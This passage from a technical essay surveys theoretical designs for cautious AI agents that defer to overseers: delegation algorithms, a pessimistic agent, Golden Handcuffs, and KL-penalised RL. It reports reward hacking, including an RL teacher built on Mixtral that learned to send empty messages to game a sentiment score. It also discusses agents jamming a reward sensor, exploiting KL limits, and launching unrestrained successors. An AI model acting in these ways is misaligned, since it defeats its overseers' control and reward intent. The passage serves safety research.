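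The check also helps when an overseer is more careful than most. The vote may at first mispredict this overseer, but the agent won't use the high setting until this overseer has used it at a similar input. This protection requires the input to include whatever makes the overseer careful. If the main is cracked and nothing in the input reflects it, the agent will still treat answers from before the crack as relevant.

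### What the guarantee costs

The parameter ε controls the trade-off. The algorithm sets r = ε^(1/n) and p = 1/√(εT), so the agent makes on the order of εT mistakes, each adding at most L × ε^(1/n) to regret. A smaller ε means fewer and smaller mistakes but more delegation. With ε = T^(−2n/(2n+1)), regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of delegations is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). These rates leave out logarithms and constant factors, including L, σ and the dimension of the class.

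For a million steps and inputs described by one number, ε is 0.0001. The agent makes about 100 mistakes, each adding at most 0.0001 to its regret, for a total of about 0.01. It delegates at random on 10% of steps and because of unfamiliar inputs on only about another 1%.

With inputs described by ten numbers, the result is nearly useless. The agent makes only about two mistakes, but the radius has grown to 0.27, so each mistake can be very serious. The leading term for regret is 0.52, and the leading term for delegation is 72% of steps. Bringing the regret term down to 0.1 would take 10^21 steps. This is because covering a ten-dimensional space with nearby examples takes an enormous number of them, and a camera image has far more than ten dimensions.

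Policies that are simple in other ways can be much easier to learn. An appendix to the paper gives a different algorithm for one-dimensional inputs and overseers whose policy changes only a few times along the line. The algorithm divides the line into small buckets, delegates once in each, and then repeats the overseer's answer. After using a bucket many times, it splits the bucket in half and delegates again. For a threshold policy on the interval from 0 to 1, with L = 1 and a million steps, one choice of bucket size guarantees regret of at most 0.04 and delegation on at most 5% of steps, with constants included in both bounds.

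The opponent may choose the inputs freely here, so an ordinary online learner could not learn the threshold policies. Oddly, the possibility of catastrophe appears to make the problem easier. This is because local generalization requires the overseer's two actions to be almost equally safe close to the cutoff. The opponent can still force any number of mistakes, but only ones that do little harm.

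### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

An agent that only avoids catastrophe may not be much use, and in the setting described so far, its actions don't affect later inputs. Plaut, Zhu and Russell end their paper with an open question about Markov decision processes in which some actions are irreversible and nothing resets the agent. They ask whether an agent in such a process can earn nearly as much reward as the overseer while delegating less and less often.

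Plaut and colleagues prove that it can. They allow infinitely many states, some of which the agent may never be able to reach again after a wrong move. Most regret theorems exclude such processes. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026), for example, assumes that the agent can travel between any two states that it could keep returning to, and leaves open whether one of its central results holds without this assumption.

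The follow-up does not need a new kind of algorithm for reward. It shows that any algorithm with a catastrophe regret of at most R, when one adds up the losses in payoff instead of multiplying the payoffs, has a reward regret of at most (T + 1) × R. The argument has four steps:

1. Split the reward regret into two parts. One is the loss from ending up in worse states than the overseer would have reached, and the other is the loss from taking worse actions in the states the agent does reach.
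2. If rewards also satisfy local generalization, they count as a payoff function, so the loss from worse actions is at most R.
3. The agent never sees payoffs, so its guarantee covers every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. Choose payoffs based on the environment's transition probabilities. The guarantee then limits how far the agent's chances of being in various states drift from the overseer's, to at most R at any time.
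4. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so this drift costs at most R per step, or T × R in total.

If R is 0.03, for instance, the agent loses at most about 30,000 units of reward over a million steps. R goes to zero as T grows, so the average loss per step does too. A variant of the theorem covers rewards that do not satisfy local generalization, if the agent also rarely mispredicts the overseer.

In a given environment, an agent can be safe without being useful. A pump that never runs never bursts the main, but it doesn't fill any tanks either. This agent has no information about what counts as a catastrophe, though, so its guarantee of avoiding one must also hold if the catastrophe is an empty tank. It can only meet such a broad guarantee by behaving almost exactly as the overseer would, which is why avoiding catastrophe can also guarantee a high reward.

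The follow-up also requires fewer random delegations for the same number of mistakes, because it makes fuller use of the assumption that the overseer's policy is in the class. Regret and the share of steps with delegation now both shrink as T^(−1/(2n+2)). The table compares the leading terms for a million steps.

| Numbers describing each input | Regret, first paper | Delegation, first paper | Regret, follow-up | Delegation, follow-up |
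|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% | 0.03 | 3% |
| 3 | 0.14 | 37% | 0.18 | 18% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% | 0.53 | 53% |

The follow-up's regret column gives both the catastrophe regret and the average loss of reward per step. When each input is a single number, the exponent is −1/4, the same as in Kosoy's bound. Kosoy's bound doesn't get worse with the dimension of the inputs, but it needs finitely many states and gets worse with the number of hypotheses. Kosoy also measures regret against the best policy, while Plaut and colleagues measure it against the overseer, so an agent that perfectly copies a mediocre overseer has no regret by their standard.

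### Whether the same class is enough

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* concludes that if a policy class is learnable when there is no risk of catastrophe, it is also learnable when there is, provided the agent can ask for help. This supports Kosoy's side of the dispute, because a designer who has found a class in which the overseer's policy is learnable doesn't need a different one for safety.

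The agent needs help, because on its own it still faces the "Heaven or Hell" problem. It also needs some assumption like local generalization. Another theorem in the paper shows this for policies that use the high setting only within one interval. These policies have VC dimension 2 and the inputs are random, so an ordinary learner would have no trouble learning them. But suppose the overseer uses the high setting in just one of 100,000 equal sections, and any departure from the overseer's policy is fatal. Over a million steps, about ten inputs will fall in that section, and an agent that delegates 10,000 times has at least a 90% chance of never delegating there. If it uses the low setting whenever it acts on its own, it makes a fatal mistake when one of those inputs arrives. If it ever guesses high, it is almost certainly in the wrong section, which is also fatal.

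Unlike the ordinary learner, the safe agent therefore needs to know which situations carry similar dangers. Whether this knowledge counts as a different prior depends partly on how "prior" is defined. Plaut, Zhu and Russell treat Bayesian inference and local generalization as alternative ways to draw conclusions about inputs where the agent hasn't delegated, and they avoid Bayesian inference because it is hard to compute. The similarity measure thus serves part of the purpose that the prior over worlds served for Kosoy. A measure that rates a fatal pressure as very similar to a harmless one can mislead the agent as badly as a prior that rules out the burst main. The result gives Shah some support on this point.

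The theorem also compares two versions of the same task, copying an overseer with and without catastrophic risk, whereas a merely capable agent might learn from reward and never need a class of overseer policies. The computational advantage over Bayesian methods is doubtful for now. For a class of VC dimension 5 and a million steps in one dimension, the upper bound on the finite list is about 10^28 policies, and the algorithm updates a weight for each. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly for this reason.

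*AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a 2026 research agenda by Plaut, offers some evidence on how well real systems recognise unfamiliar situations. It describes experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to collect it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall. They then let the agent hand over to an expert for the rest of a level whenever a detector flagged the situation as unfamiliar.

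The more sophisticated detectors did no better than handing over at random. In one of the two best methods, the agent asked for help when its most likely action had a low probability. In the other, it asked with a fixed probability at every step, which mostly triggered in levels that were taking a long time. This worked only because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. A coin in a new place changes few pixels but changes which action is right, so a simple measure of distance would rate the situation as familiar. The theorems assume exact distances in a suitable encoding, which these detectors did not come close to providing.

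Plaut lists the similarity assumption as an open problem and notes that it fits badly with near misses. Two cars passing within centimetres of each other and two cars colliding are very similar situations, but only the collision is irreparable.

A later paper, *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025), removes the overseer but keeps a similar assumption. The agent can follow a policy it learned earlier or do nothing. Doing nothing always gives a reward of 0, while following the policy gives at most 1 but can be arbitrarily bad. The agent knows one kind of input where the policy works, and the reward changes at a limited rate as inputs become less familiar. If inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, the agent can explore cautiously outwards from the familiar region, and its average regret goes to zero.

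This fails when every input is very unfamiliar. Suppose all inputs in a run of T steps are at distance T from the familiar one. The policy might earn a reward of 1 everywhere, or its reward might fall steadily with distance to about −LT. An agent that never tries the policy loses T units of reward in the good case, and an agent that tries it even once loses about LT in the bad case. The cautious algorithm's regret bound also grows exponentially with the dimension of the inputs, so without an overseer the agent depends even more heavily on a good measure of similarity.

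Ebtekar and Cohen keep the overseer but go back to a universal prior over worlds. The agent uses its uncertainty under that prior to decide when to hand over control.

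## Adding hypotheses in which new events are ruinous

If an agent cannot measure how similar two situations are, it needs some other reason to be wary of unfamiliar ones. In two designs for cautious agents, this reason comes from the prior. For any event that has never happened, the prior includes a ruinous variant of the truth, which matches the truth until the event happens and then predicts permanent disaster. Past observations cannot count against this hypothesis, because it predicted them all as well as the truth did. The agent can therefore never be completely sure that a new event is harmless, so in both designs it leaves new events to the overseer.

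These two designs differ from a dogmatic prior, which puts most of its weight on ruinous variants that the agent never tests. The designs give such variants little weight, and the overseer can refute one by causing the event while the agent watches.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

The earlier design comes from Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. Their agent has a list of hypotheses about the world, which may be infinite, and a separate list of models of the overseer. Rewards and values lie between 0 and 1. A number β, also between 0 and 1, sets how pessimistic the agent is. At each step, the agent does the following:

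1. Rank the hypotheses about the world by posterior probability, and collect them from the top until they hold more than β of the total.
2. Find the lowest value that each policy has under any collected hypothesis. This is the policy's *pessimistic value*. Pick the policy with the highest one.
3. Draw one hypothesis about the world and one model of the overseer from the posterior, and calculate what that overseer would earn in that world.
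4. Delegate if the overseer would earn more than the pessimistic value plus a random positive amount, or if every policy has a pessimistic value of zero. Otherwise follow the policy from step 2.

In the pump example, the high setting fills the tank 90% of the time under hypothesis A, fills it 30% of the time under B, and bursts the main under C. Suppose the program now gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.97, 0.01 and 0.02. With β = 0.95, it collects only A and uses the high setting. With β = 0.98, it also collects C, under which the high setting is worth 0, so it uses the low setting, which is worth 0.5.

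The program then decides whether to delegate. It will usually draw A, under which an overseer who uses the high setting 60% of the time would earn 0.74, or 0.24 more than the pessimistic value. If the random amount is uniform between 0 and 2, the program delegates on about 12% of such steps. Once the overseer has used the high setting and the main has held, C is ruled out and the program can use that setting too.

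Setting β below 1 keeps the agent from planning for every conceivable disaster. Cohen and Hutter mention Chris Gaskett's 2003 experimental finding that always planning for the worst possible outcome does more harm than good.

They prove two results about reward, assuming that the lists contain the true world and the true overseer. With probability 1, the value of the agent's policy eventually matches or exceeds the overseer's, up to an arbitrarily small gap, and the probability of delegating goes to zero. Roughly, a hypothesis that stays in the collected set forever must end up correctly predicting the results of the agent's own policy. If the overseer still seems to do better, the agent keeps delegating and learns what the overseer's way of acting leads to, so the difference cannot last. The results also require true rewards to stay above some small positive number, which a designer can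 arrange by giving a small reward even for an empty tank.

The results give no rates, because traps rule out regret bounds in worlds this general. They also compare the agent with the overseer from whatever situation the agent has reached, so they would hold even for an agent in a trap, and safety needs a separate proof.

### Why the doubt remains

An event, in this theory, is any condition that a history of actions and observations can meet at the moment someone acts, such as "someone has just used the high setting". Let w be the prior weight of the true hypothesis. Let c be the prior weight of its ruinous variant for the event, divided by w. The theorem is that the agent's chance of ever being the first to cause the event is at most

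(1 − β) / (c × w).

The proof has five steps:

1. The true hypothesis and its ruinous variant give the same probability to everything the agent sees until the event happens. Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by the same factor, so their ratio stays at c.
2. The hypotheses that the agent has not collected hold less than 1 − β of the posterior between them. If the variant's weight is above 1 − β, the agent must therefore have collected it.
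3. Any action that causes the event is then worth 0 in the worst case.
4. If some other policy has a positive pessimistic value, the agent prefers it. If none has, the agent delegates. Either way, it does not cause the event itself.
5. The agent can therefore cause the event only if the posterior weight of the truth falls to (1 − β)/c or below at some point.

The chance in step 5 is limited because the reciprocal of the truth's weight behaves like the price of a fair bet. Whatever the agent does, the expected price after the next observation equals the current price. If the price had more than a 1/k chance of ever reaching k times its starting level, someone could make money on average by buying at the start and selling at that level, which is impossible with a fair bet. So the truth has at most a 1/k chance of ever falling to 1/k of its prior weight. For example, if A is true and its weight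 starts at 0.2, that weight has at most a 10% chance of ever falling to 0.02. Setting k = cw/(1 − β) gives the theorem.

This limits the total risk over the agent's whole life, however long that is.

### How pessimistic the agent has to be

The two weights in the bound can make it very demanding. Suppose the true hypothesis has a weight w of 2^(−20), roughly one in a million, and its ruinous variant takes 10 more bits to describe, so that c is 2^(−10). Then c × w is 2^(−30). For a 99% chance of safety, 1 − β can be at most 1% of this product, or about 9 in a trillion. The agent then has to plan for the worst among hypotheses that cover 99.9999999991% of its posterior.

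| Weight of the truth | Ratio c | Largest 1 − β for 99% safety |
|---|---|---|
| 2^(−20) | 2^(−10) | 9 × 10^(−12) |
| 2^(−20) | 2^(−20) | 9 × 10^(−15) |
| 2^(−100) | 2^(−10) | 8 × 10^(−36) |
| 1/2 | 2^(−10) | 5 × 10^(−6) |

Cohen and Hutter reply that w is less of a problem than it appears, because the overseer can choose the first N actions and the agent can then use its posterior as its new prior. By then the truth might have a large weight, as in the last row, where the agent can safely ignore up to 5 in a million of its posterior instead of 9 in a trillion.

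This helps, within limits. The overseer can raise c only by causing the event, because the truth and its variant agree about everything else. Causing the event refutes the variant, so the agent no longer has this reason to avoid it. The truth's weight also stops rising if some rivals differ from it only in situations that the overseer never enters. With 1,000 such rivals, each as probable as the truth, w stays below one in a thousand.

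Extreme pessimism is less of a handicap when observations can settle a question. Suppose that A is true and that A and B start out equally likely. Each use of the high setting divides the odds of B by about 2.2 on average. The probability of B falls below 5% after about 4 uses, and below 9 in a trillion after about 32. An agent can wait that long if its overseer often uses the high setting.

Some events, such as the arrival of step 1,000, happen whatever the agent does. Like any other event, this one has a ruinous variant. If the agent has collected that variant when the step arrives, every policy is worth 0 in the worst case, so the agent delegates. An ordinary reward then rules out the variant. Cohen and Hutter prove that such delegations happen only finitely often.

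### The closure condition

Step 2 of the proof works only if the ruinous variant is in the hypothesis class. The pump program that had only A and B as hypotheses therefore lacked the proof's protection. C is a ruinous variant of A for the event "someone uses the high setting", since A and C agree until that happens. Kosoy's designer has to think of C and add it to the class.

Cohen and Hutter avoid this by using a class that contains every hypothesis a computer can run within certain limits of time and memory. A program for the variant runs the program for the original and also checks at each step whether the event has happened. The variant is in the class if the check takes little enough time and memory to keep the whole program within the limits. When the limit is polynomial time, for instance, the theorem applies to every event that a program can recognise in polynomial time.

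The general requirement, called a *closure condition*, is that if the class contains a hypothesis, it also contains that hypothesis's ruinous variant for each event the designer worries about. A finite list can meet a simple version of this condition, because the proof uses only one variant of the true hypothesis per event. For 10 possible worlds and 100 events, the list needs 10 ordinary hypotheses and 1,000 variants.

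With a class defined by computing limits, the designer needs only an upper limit on how much computation it takes to recognise the disaster, and doesn't have to describe it or even think of it. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (michaelcohen, 2020), the forum post presenting Cohen's paper of the same name, gives the example event "Everyone is probably about to be dead". A more complicated event still requires a higher β, because a longer description makes c smaller.

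### Who takes the last step

The theorem concerns only who takes the action that completes the event, so it does not rule out an agent that brings the event closer. Cohen and Hutter discuss an overseer who tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns 1/2. However high β is, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, so an observer who tests for a slight bias towards heads will become 99% sure that the coin is not fair. Cohen and Hutter had wondered whether a very pessimistic agent would become indistinguishable from its overseer, and this example shows that it does not.

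That moment is itself a simple event, so with a high enough β, the agent almost certainly does not complete it. Both results can hold only if the agent biases the record until it is just short of the observer's threshold and the overseer, who is still tossing a fair coin, then happens to throw the deciding head. This is harmless here, but a program might also leave the pump in a state where the overseer's ordinary next action bursts the main. The program would first have to reach that state without causing any other simple, unprecedented event, which makes such a failure harder to bring about but does not rule it out.

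The same gap exists for delayed harm. michaelcohen answers that "taking an action that will eventually cause the disaster with probability at least p" is also an event, and the agent causes it when it acts. The theorem covers this event too, if the hypothesis class is large enough. But predicting a disaster can take far more computation than recognising one, so a class that satisfies the closure condition for the disaster may not satisfy it for the event of taking an action that leads to the disaster.

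Under similar conditions, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never takes an action that the overseer would never take. Kosoy's algorithm checks for such actions explicitly, whereas here the result follows from applying the theorem to the event "someone does what the overseer never would". The overseer also does not have to watch for danger. Cohen and Hutter point out that an overseer may fail to recognise a complicated sequence of actions that leads to disaster, yet be very unlikely to carry it out by accident. Shah's worry about an agent that builds a gadget the overseer does not understand is an example.

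Pessimism may also help with corrupted rewards. Suppose two of the pump program's hypotheses fit all its data. In one, reward depends on what the float shows, and in the other, on whether the operators are satisfied. Jamming the float would bring high reward under the first and little under the second, so a program that has both in its collection expects little from jamming in the worst case. Kosoy's approach requires the designer to mark such states as corrupt and rewrite the hypotheses, whereas the pessimistic agent only needs to keep the second hypothesis in its collection. michaelcohen expects this to require a much lower β than the theorem does. The argument is informal, and Cohen and Hutter recommend taking the danger of a tampering agent more seriously than their reassurance about it.

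### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen's agent, which they described in April 2026, maximises *average* reward under its posterior. Their design makes it cautious by widening the range of rewards it considers possible. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's hypotheses may include rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number that the designer chooses. An agent that has been earning good rewards therefore believes it could lose a great deal from anything new.

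The agent uses the universal prior and can call on one or more overseers. At step t it works like this:

1. Calculate the highest expected value of any policy under the posterior, including the hypotheses with negative rewards.
2. If this value is −1 or less, let an overseer act.
3. Otherwise, with probability t^(−1/3), draw an overseer at random and let it act for about ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the discount.
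4. If neither applies, take the action with the highest expected value.

Suppose the pump program is sure of A, except that it gives 1/1024 of A's weight to a variant in which the high setting is ruinous. With rewards between 0 and 1, the variant lowers the value of the high setting from 0.9 to 0.899, so the program uses that setting at once. With L = 100, the high setting is still worth 0.80. With L = 1,000, it is worth −0.08, and the program prefers the low setting until an overseer has tried the high one.

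The safety proof relies on how the universal prior treats random programs. Such a program can combine an ordinary hypothesis that produces the observations with a "watcher" that reads the history. If the watcher halts, the reward is −L from then on. Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises an event E. Some watcher of about that length halts the first time E happens. So just after E first happens, the agent assigns permanent ruin a probability of at least 2^(−K(E) − constant), whatever else it has seen.

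If the probability of ruin is p, the value of any policy is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. This is −1 or less once p reaches 2/(L + 1). An action that causes E for the first time is therefore worth −1 or less if

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

where C is a constant that does not depend on E or L. But the agent acts for itself only when its best action is worth more than −1, so it never chooses that action. If an overseer causes E instead, the agent's estimate drops and it immediately hands over control. The overseer can then take precautions, such as shutting it down.

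This agent is never the first to cause an event, whereas the pessimistic agent only *probably* avoids being the first. The condition on L doesn't depend on the weight of the true hypothesis. Every ordinary hypothesis has its own ruinous variants, in about the same proportions, so the argument works whichever ordinary hypothesis the agent currently believes. The argument doesn't require the true hypothesis to be in the class, although the guarantee about reward does.

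One precedent may not be enough to let the agent cause an event E, because "E has happened for the tenth time" is also an event and takes only a few more bits to describe than E. According to Ebtekar and Cohen's result, the agent can cause the nth occurrence only if n × (log₂(n + 1))² is greater than L × 2^(−K(E) − C), so simple events need more precedents than complicated ones. For an event of 10 bits and L = 2^20, with C ignored, the overseers must have caused the event 37 times before the agent can.

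### What the agent earns and how often it defers

The reward guarantee concerns the agent's shortfall at each step, which is how much more the best overseer would earn starting from the situation the agent has reached. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected sum of squared shortfalls over T steps grows no faster than T^(2/3) × ln T. The typical shortfall therefore shrinks roughly as T^(−1/6), so halving it takes about 64 times as many steps. This is slow, but Cohen and Hutter proved no rate for the pessimistic agent.

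The agent delegates partly to explore. With γ = 0.9, the bound allows about 345,000 exploratory steps in the first million and about 52 million (5%) in the first billion.

The other delegations are for safety, when the agent's estimate falls to −1 or less. Their expected number is at most

L × ln(1/w) / (1 − γ),

however long the agent runs. The estimate can fall that far only if the agent expects a negative reward, at some point in the discounted future, with an average probability of at least 1/L. True rewards are never negative, so every such expectation turns out to be wrong. A Bayesian agent that gives the truth a weight of w can make only a limited total amount of this kind of error, in proportion to ln(1/w).

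### The price of a large L

The designer has to choose an L that is exponential in the length of the event. If K(E) is 20 bits and C is ignored, L must be about a million. The safety deferrals grow in proportion to L, and for a single overseer the main part of the bound on squared shortfalls is

T^(2/3) × [ln T / (4(1 − γ)) + 4(L + 2)² ln(1/w) + 6(L + 1)²],

which grows roughly as L². The table uses γ = 0.9 and w = 2^(−20). Since a shortfall is at most 1, the total for T steps can never exceed T, and the last column gives the number of steps after which the full bound first falls below that.

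| L | Most safety deferrals expected | Steps before the reward bound is informative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 139 | 200 million |
| 1,000 | 139,000 | 2 × 10^23 |
| 1,000,000 | 139 million | 2 × 10^41 |

The 139 million deferrals might be tolerable in a fast system, since they are about 0.01% of a trillion steps. The reward guarantee is of no practical use, because even at a billion steps per second, the agent would have to run for more than 10^24 years before the bound excluded the worst possible performance. These are upper bounds, and a real agent might do far better, but the theorem doesn't show that it will in a run of realistic length.

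Each additional bit in the description of the event or in the constant C doubles L, which doubles the limit on deferrals and quadruples most of the reward bound. If C were only 10 bits, L would have to be about a billion to cover the same event.

Ebtekar and Cohen also show that their agent never takes an action that none of its overseers would take, provided that short programs describe the overseers. But a short program can't describe a person. If an overseer's habits took 65,000 bits to describe, about the length of the interview transcripts in the study by Park and colleagues, the formula would require an L of around 2^65,000.

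### Whether this is a different prior

Each of these agents needs hypotheses that a merely capable agent could do without. A ruinous variant never predicts anything better than the hypothesis it copies. If the event is harmless, the variant only discourages the agent from something it could have used.

In theory, however, the capable agent already has these hypotheses. The universal prior covers all computable hypotheses, so it satisfies the closure condition for every event that a program can recognise. It would even be hard to remove them all. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) explain in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that the standard universal prior includes programs that produce observations for a while and then stop, because no algorithm can pick out the programs that never stop.

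Some theorists interpret the probability that the observations stop as a chance of death, which is equivalent to a permanent reward of zero. Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which one action earns 1 per round, while the other earns 2 but has a 50% chance each time of ending everything before it pays. If each round counts half as much as the one before, the first action is worth 1 and the second only 2/3, so an ordinary agent that maximises expected reward would avoid the second without any special caution. Wyeth and Hutter also suggest that the probability of the observations stopping could instead represent total ignorance about what comes next. They know of no strong argument that this probability tends to match a real chance of death.

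This supports Kosoy in the case of the pessimistic agent. An agent with the universal prior, or with all hypotheses that run in polynomial time, could keep its prior and become safer by changing how it chooses actions. AIXI has the same variants in which new events are ruinous, but it mostly disregards them because it averages over its hypotheses and each variant has little weight.

Golden Handcuffs changes the prior, since a designer who cared only about capability and knew that rewards lie between 0 and 1 would have no reason to include a reward of −L. Kosoy could fairly reply that the change is small, because the agent still weights programs by their length and the designer has only added one more reward for them to produce. But that reward makes very improbable hypotheses dominate the agent's decisions, as the designer intends.

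The case for Shah is stronger for a practical agent, which cannot use the universal prior. Someone who wants an efficient set of hypotheses will drop those that take up memory and never improve a prediction. Kosoy's own algorithm discards hypotheses whose weight is below a threshold, and these would often include a ruinous variant with a thousandth of the true hypothesis's weight. A trained network could also give these variants much less weight than their length suggests, and testing its predictions would not reveal this before the events happened.

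A designer might be able to supply the missing hypotheses separately. michaelcohen imagines approximating the pessimistic agent with an adversary that examines each plan and searches for a simple model of the world that fits all past observations but makes the plan look bad. The ordinary prior could then stay unchanged, and the adversary would construct ruinous variants when the agent needed them. The adversary would still need a measure of simplicity, and its judgement would determine which plans the agent rejected.

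### What the restraint costs

Neither agent can tell a harmful new event from a beneficial one. One untried pump setting might fill the tank twice as fast and another might burst the main, but the hypothesis that the setting is ruinous has the same standing in both cases. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent may be unable to achieve results that require better performance than any overseer can achieve. They suggest using more powerful or adventurous overseers, if formal methods can show that these are safe.

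Cohen and Hutter are more hopeful that an agent can surpass people. They tentatively suggest that people "very often" fail to notice patterns in their surroundings that are 99% likely to be real, given what they have observed. An agent with β = 0.99 should be able to exploit those patterns. But in the example above, safety required a β of 99.9999999991%, and people probably overlook fewer patterns that certain, especially where data are scarce. An agent with that higher β could still do well at a repetitive task, where it might collect enough data within a day.

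michaelcohen concedes that the agent might never become much better than a person at the level of pessimism that makes it safe. Shah, who commented on the post, thought it an underrated point that avoiding an existential catastrophe requires, in a sense, only that AI systems do nothing drastic in new situations. Even so, Shah doubted that a method which knows nothing about human values could be safe enough to rule out every catastrophe and useful enough to replace other kinds of AI.

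Both designs also depend on their overseers. Liaw and Plaut note that a capable overseer can be costly or impractical at scale, and no person could handle 139 million deferrals. The overseer must also never cause the disaster itself, which is hard because it has to take over in whatever situation the agent has created.

Neither agent's decisions can be computed exactly in practice. The pessimistic agent plans by considering every possible sequence of actions and outcomes up to a certain depth, which is 44 steps when γ = 0.9 and the tolerance is 0.01. The pump has two settings and two outcomes, so the agent must evaluate 4^44 sequences, or about 3 × 10^26, under each collected hypothesis. Golden Handcuffs uses the full universal prior, so no program can compute its values exactly or decide in every case whether they have fallen to −1. Ebtekar and Cohen think existing machine learning techniques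 might be adapted to their design if deep networks succeed because they approximate a universal predictor, as some research suggests. But an approximation could lose the safety guarantee, because the proof depends on hypotheses with tiny weights, which a rough approximation is likely to get wrong.

Finally, the agent might build a successor without its own restraints. An overseer who takes control of the original may then be unable to stop the new one. Launching a successor is an event, so a large enough L would stop the agent from being the first to launch one. But L has to match the length of the shortest program that can recognise a successor in the agent's history, and a successor could look like any other software. If the overseers regularly write and run programs, the event "someone launches a program" has already happened many times, and only a much longer description would distinguish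 an unrestrained copy of the agent from a harmless program.

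## How a simplicity prior can favour harmful hypotheses

A simplicity prior includes many hypotheses that agree with the truth until something new happens and then depart from it. The pessimistic agent and Golden Handcuffs rely on the ones that predict ruin. Others can make an agent less safe by predicting that the overseer will suddenly start doing something harmful, or that a harmful action will turn out well.

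### Keeping an agent close to an imitator

Developers often train a language model in two stages. The model first learns to predict text that people have written, then learns to earn reward while staying close to the original predictor. Staying close should stop it from earning reward in ways that no person would.

The usual measure of closeness is the *KL divergence*. If an agent takes action a with probability π(a), and the predictor gives that action probability β(a), the divergence is

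KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) × log₂(π(a) / β(a)),

where the sum covers all actions. This is the average evidence, in bits, that an observer gets from one action for the view that the agent chose it and not the predictor. Suppose a predictor of the pump's operator gives the high setting a probability of 1%. An agent that always uses the high setting then has a divergence of log₂(100), or 6.6 bits, at that step. If the predictor gave the high setting no probability at all, the divergence would be infinite, so any finite limit would rule the setting out.

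Developers can also subtract the divergence from the reward as a penalty. The best policy's probability for each output is then the predictor's probability multiplied by e^reward and rescaled, as *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) explains. The predictor acts as a prior and the reward as evidence. An output with a one-in-a-million probability under the predictor becomes 99.8% likely if it earns 20 more units of reward than any other output.

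The developers want the agent to stay close to the people, but they only have a predictor of those people, and an agent can be close to the predictor without being close to the people. Suppose the operator never uses the high setting, while the predictor and the agent both use it 1% of the time. The agent's divergence from the predictor is zero and the operator's divergence from the predictor is only 0.014 bits, but the agent's divergence from the operator is infinite.

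A Bayesian predictor creates a further problem because it treats the agent's own actions as evidence about the operator. Suppose the 1% probability it gives the high setting comes entirely from the hypothesis that the operator has switched to that setting permanently. The agent's first use of the high setting incurs a penalty of 6.6 bits. It also raises the hypothesis's probability to 1, so the predictor then predicts the high setting at every step, and later uses incur no penalty. The agent can keep the pump on high for a million steps with a total penalty of 6.6 bits.

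### Why new situations leave an opening

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues prove that a Bayesian predictor with the universal prior always leaves an opening of this kind. Their agent maximises a reward that is slightly wrong, like the reading of the float in the pump's tank. Nearly maximal reward may then require something unsafe, like jamming the float. The proof works as follows:

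1. Let π* be a policy that earns nearly the highest possible reward. A short program can find it by searching, provided that the rule for the reward is short.
2. Take any hypothesis about how the operator behaves, and build a variant that agrees with it until some new event E happens and then follows π*.
3. The variant's program is at most Δ bits longer, so its prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's. Δ adds up the description lengths of the reward rule, the event and a number that the search needs, plus a constant.
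4. The variant and the original make the same predictions until E happens, so earlier data cannot change the ratio of their weights.
5. When E happens, at least 2^(−Δ) of the predictor's probability therefore belongs to hypotheses that follow π*. An agent that follows π* from then on has a total divergence of at most Δ bits, however long it runs.

If Δ were 60 bits, for example, even a limit of one millionth of a bit per step would allow 1,000 bits over a billion steps, which is far more than the agent needs.

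The number in step 3 is the least clear part of the bound. It is the target reward multiplied by the probability of everything that has happened so far, and it could take many bits to write down. Lowering the target slightly can give a product with a shorter description, but it gives up some reward.

Step 2 uses the same construction that produced the ruinous variants, but replaces ruin with harmful behaviour. An agent that only has to stay close to an average over hypotheses can exploit such variants.

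More training data helps very little. It makes the simplest new event more complicated, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the description length of the simplest event yet to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. One reason is that some enormous numbers have short descriptions. The arrival of step 10^(10^10), for example, is a simple event that no agent has seen. This is also a weakness in the result, since the simplest new event may come too late to matter. Cohen and colleagues' practical comparison is more persuasive. Developers of self-driving cars have enormous datasets, yet their cars still encounter new road conditions all the time.

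Replacing KL divergence with another measure of closeness, such as total variation distance, would not solve the problem. Total variation distance depends on the differences between probabilities, not their ratios. An agent with a limit on this distance raises the probability only of actions that are best for its flawed reward, even if it has a perfect copy of the trusted policy. A limit on KL divergence at least rules out any action to which the predictor assigns zero probability.

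### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in Mixtral, an open language model then close to the state of the art. Mixtral wrote a student's side of a chat, and an agent built on Mixtral wrote the teacher's side. Another program scored each of the student's replies from 0 to 1 for positive sentiment, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each chat ended after 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers limited the agent's total divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats per chat (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

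The agent learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies too, each of which scored a neutral 0.5. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it on the first few empty messages. Mixtral then predicted more of them, so continuing used very little of the budget. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fit more replies into the chat. A budget of 10 nats was too small for all of this, and the agent silenced the chat only some of the time.

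A budget of 10 nats roughly allows behaviour that the predictor would produce once in 22,000 chats. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps responding with silence to a student apologising for being a bother. If they are right, the agent's behaviour was further from human behaviour than its budget suggests. When the researchers lengthened the chats without raising the budget, the average divergence per token fell, but empty messages were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20.

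They also asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to compare pairs of chats. The table shows how often it preferred the more heavily optimised teacher.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
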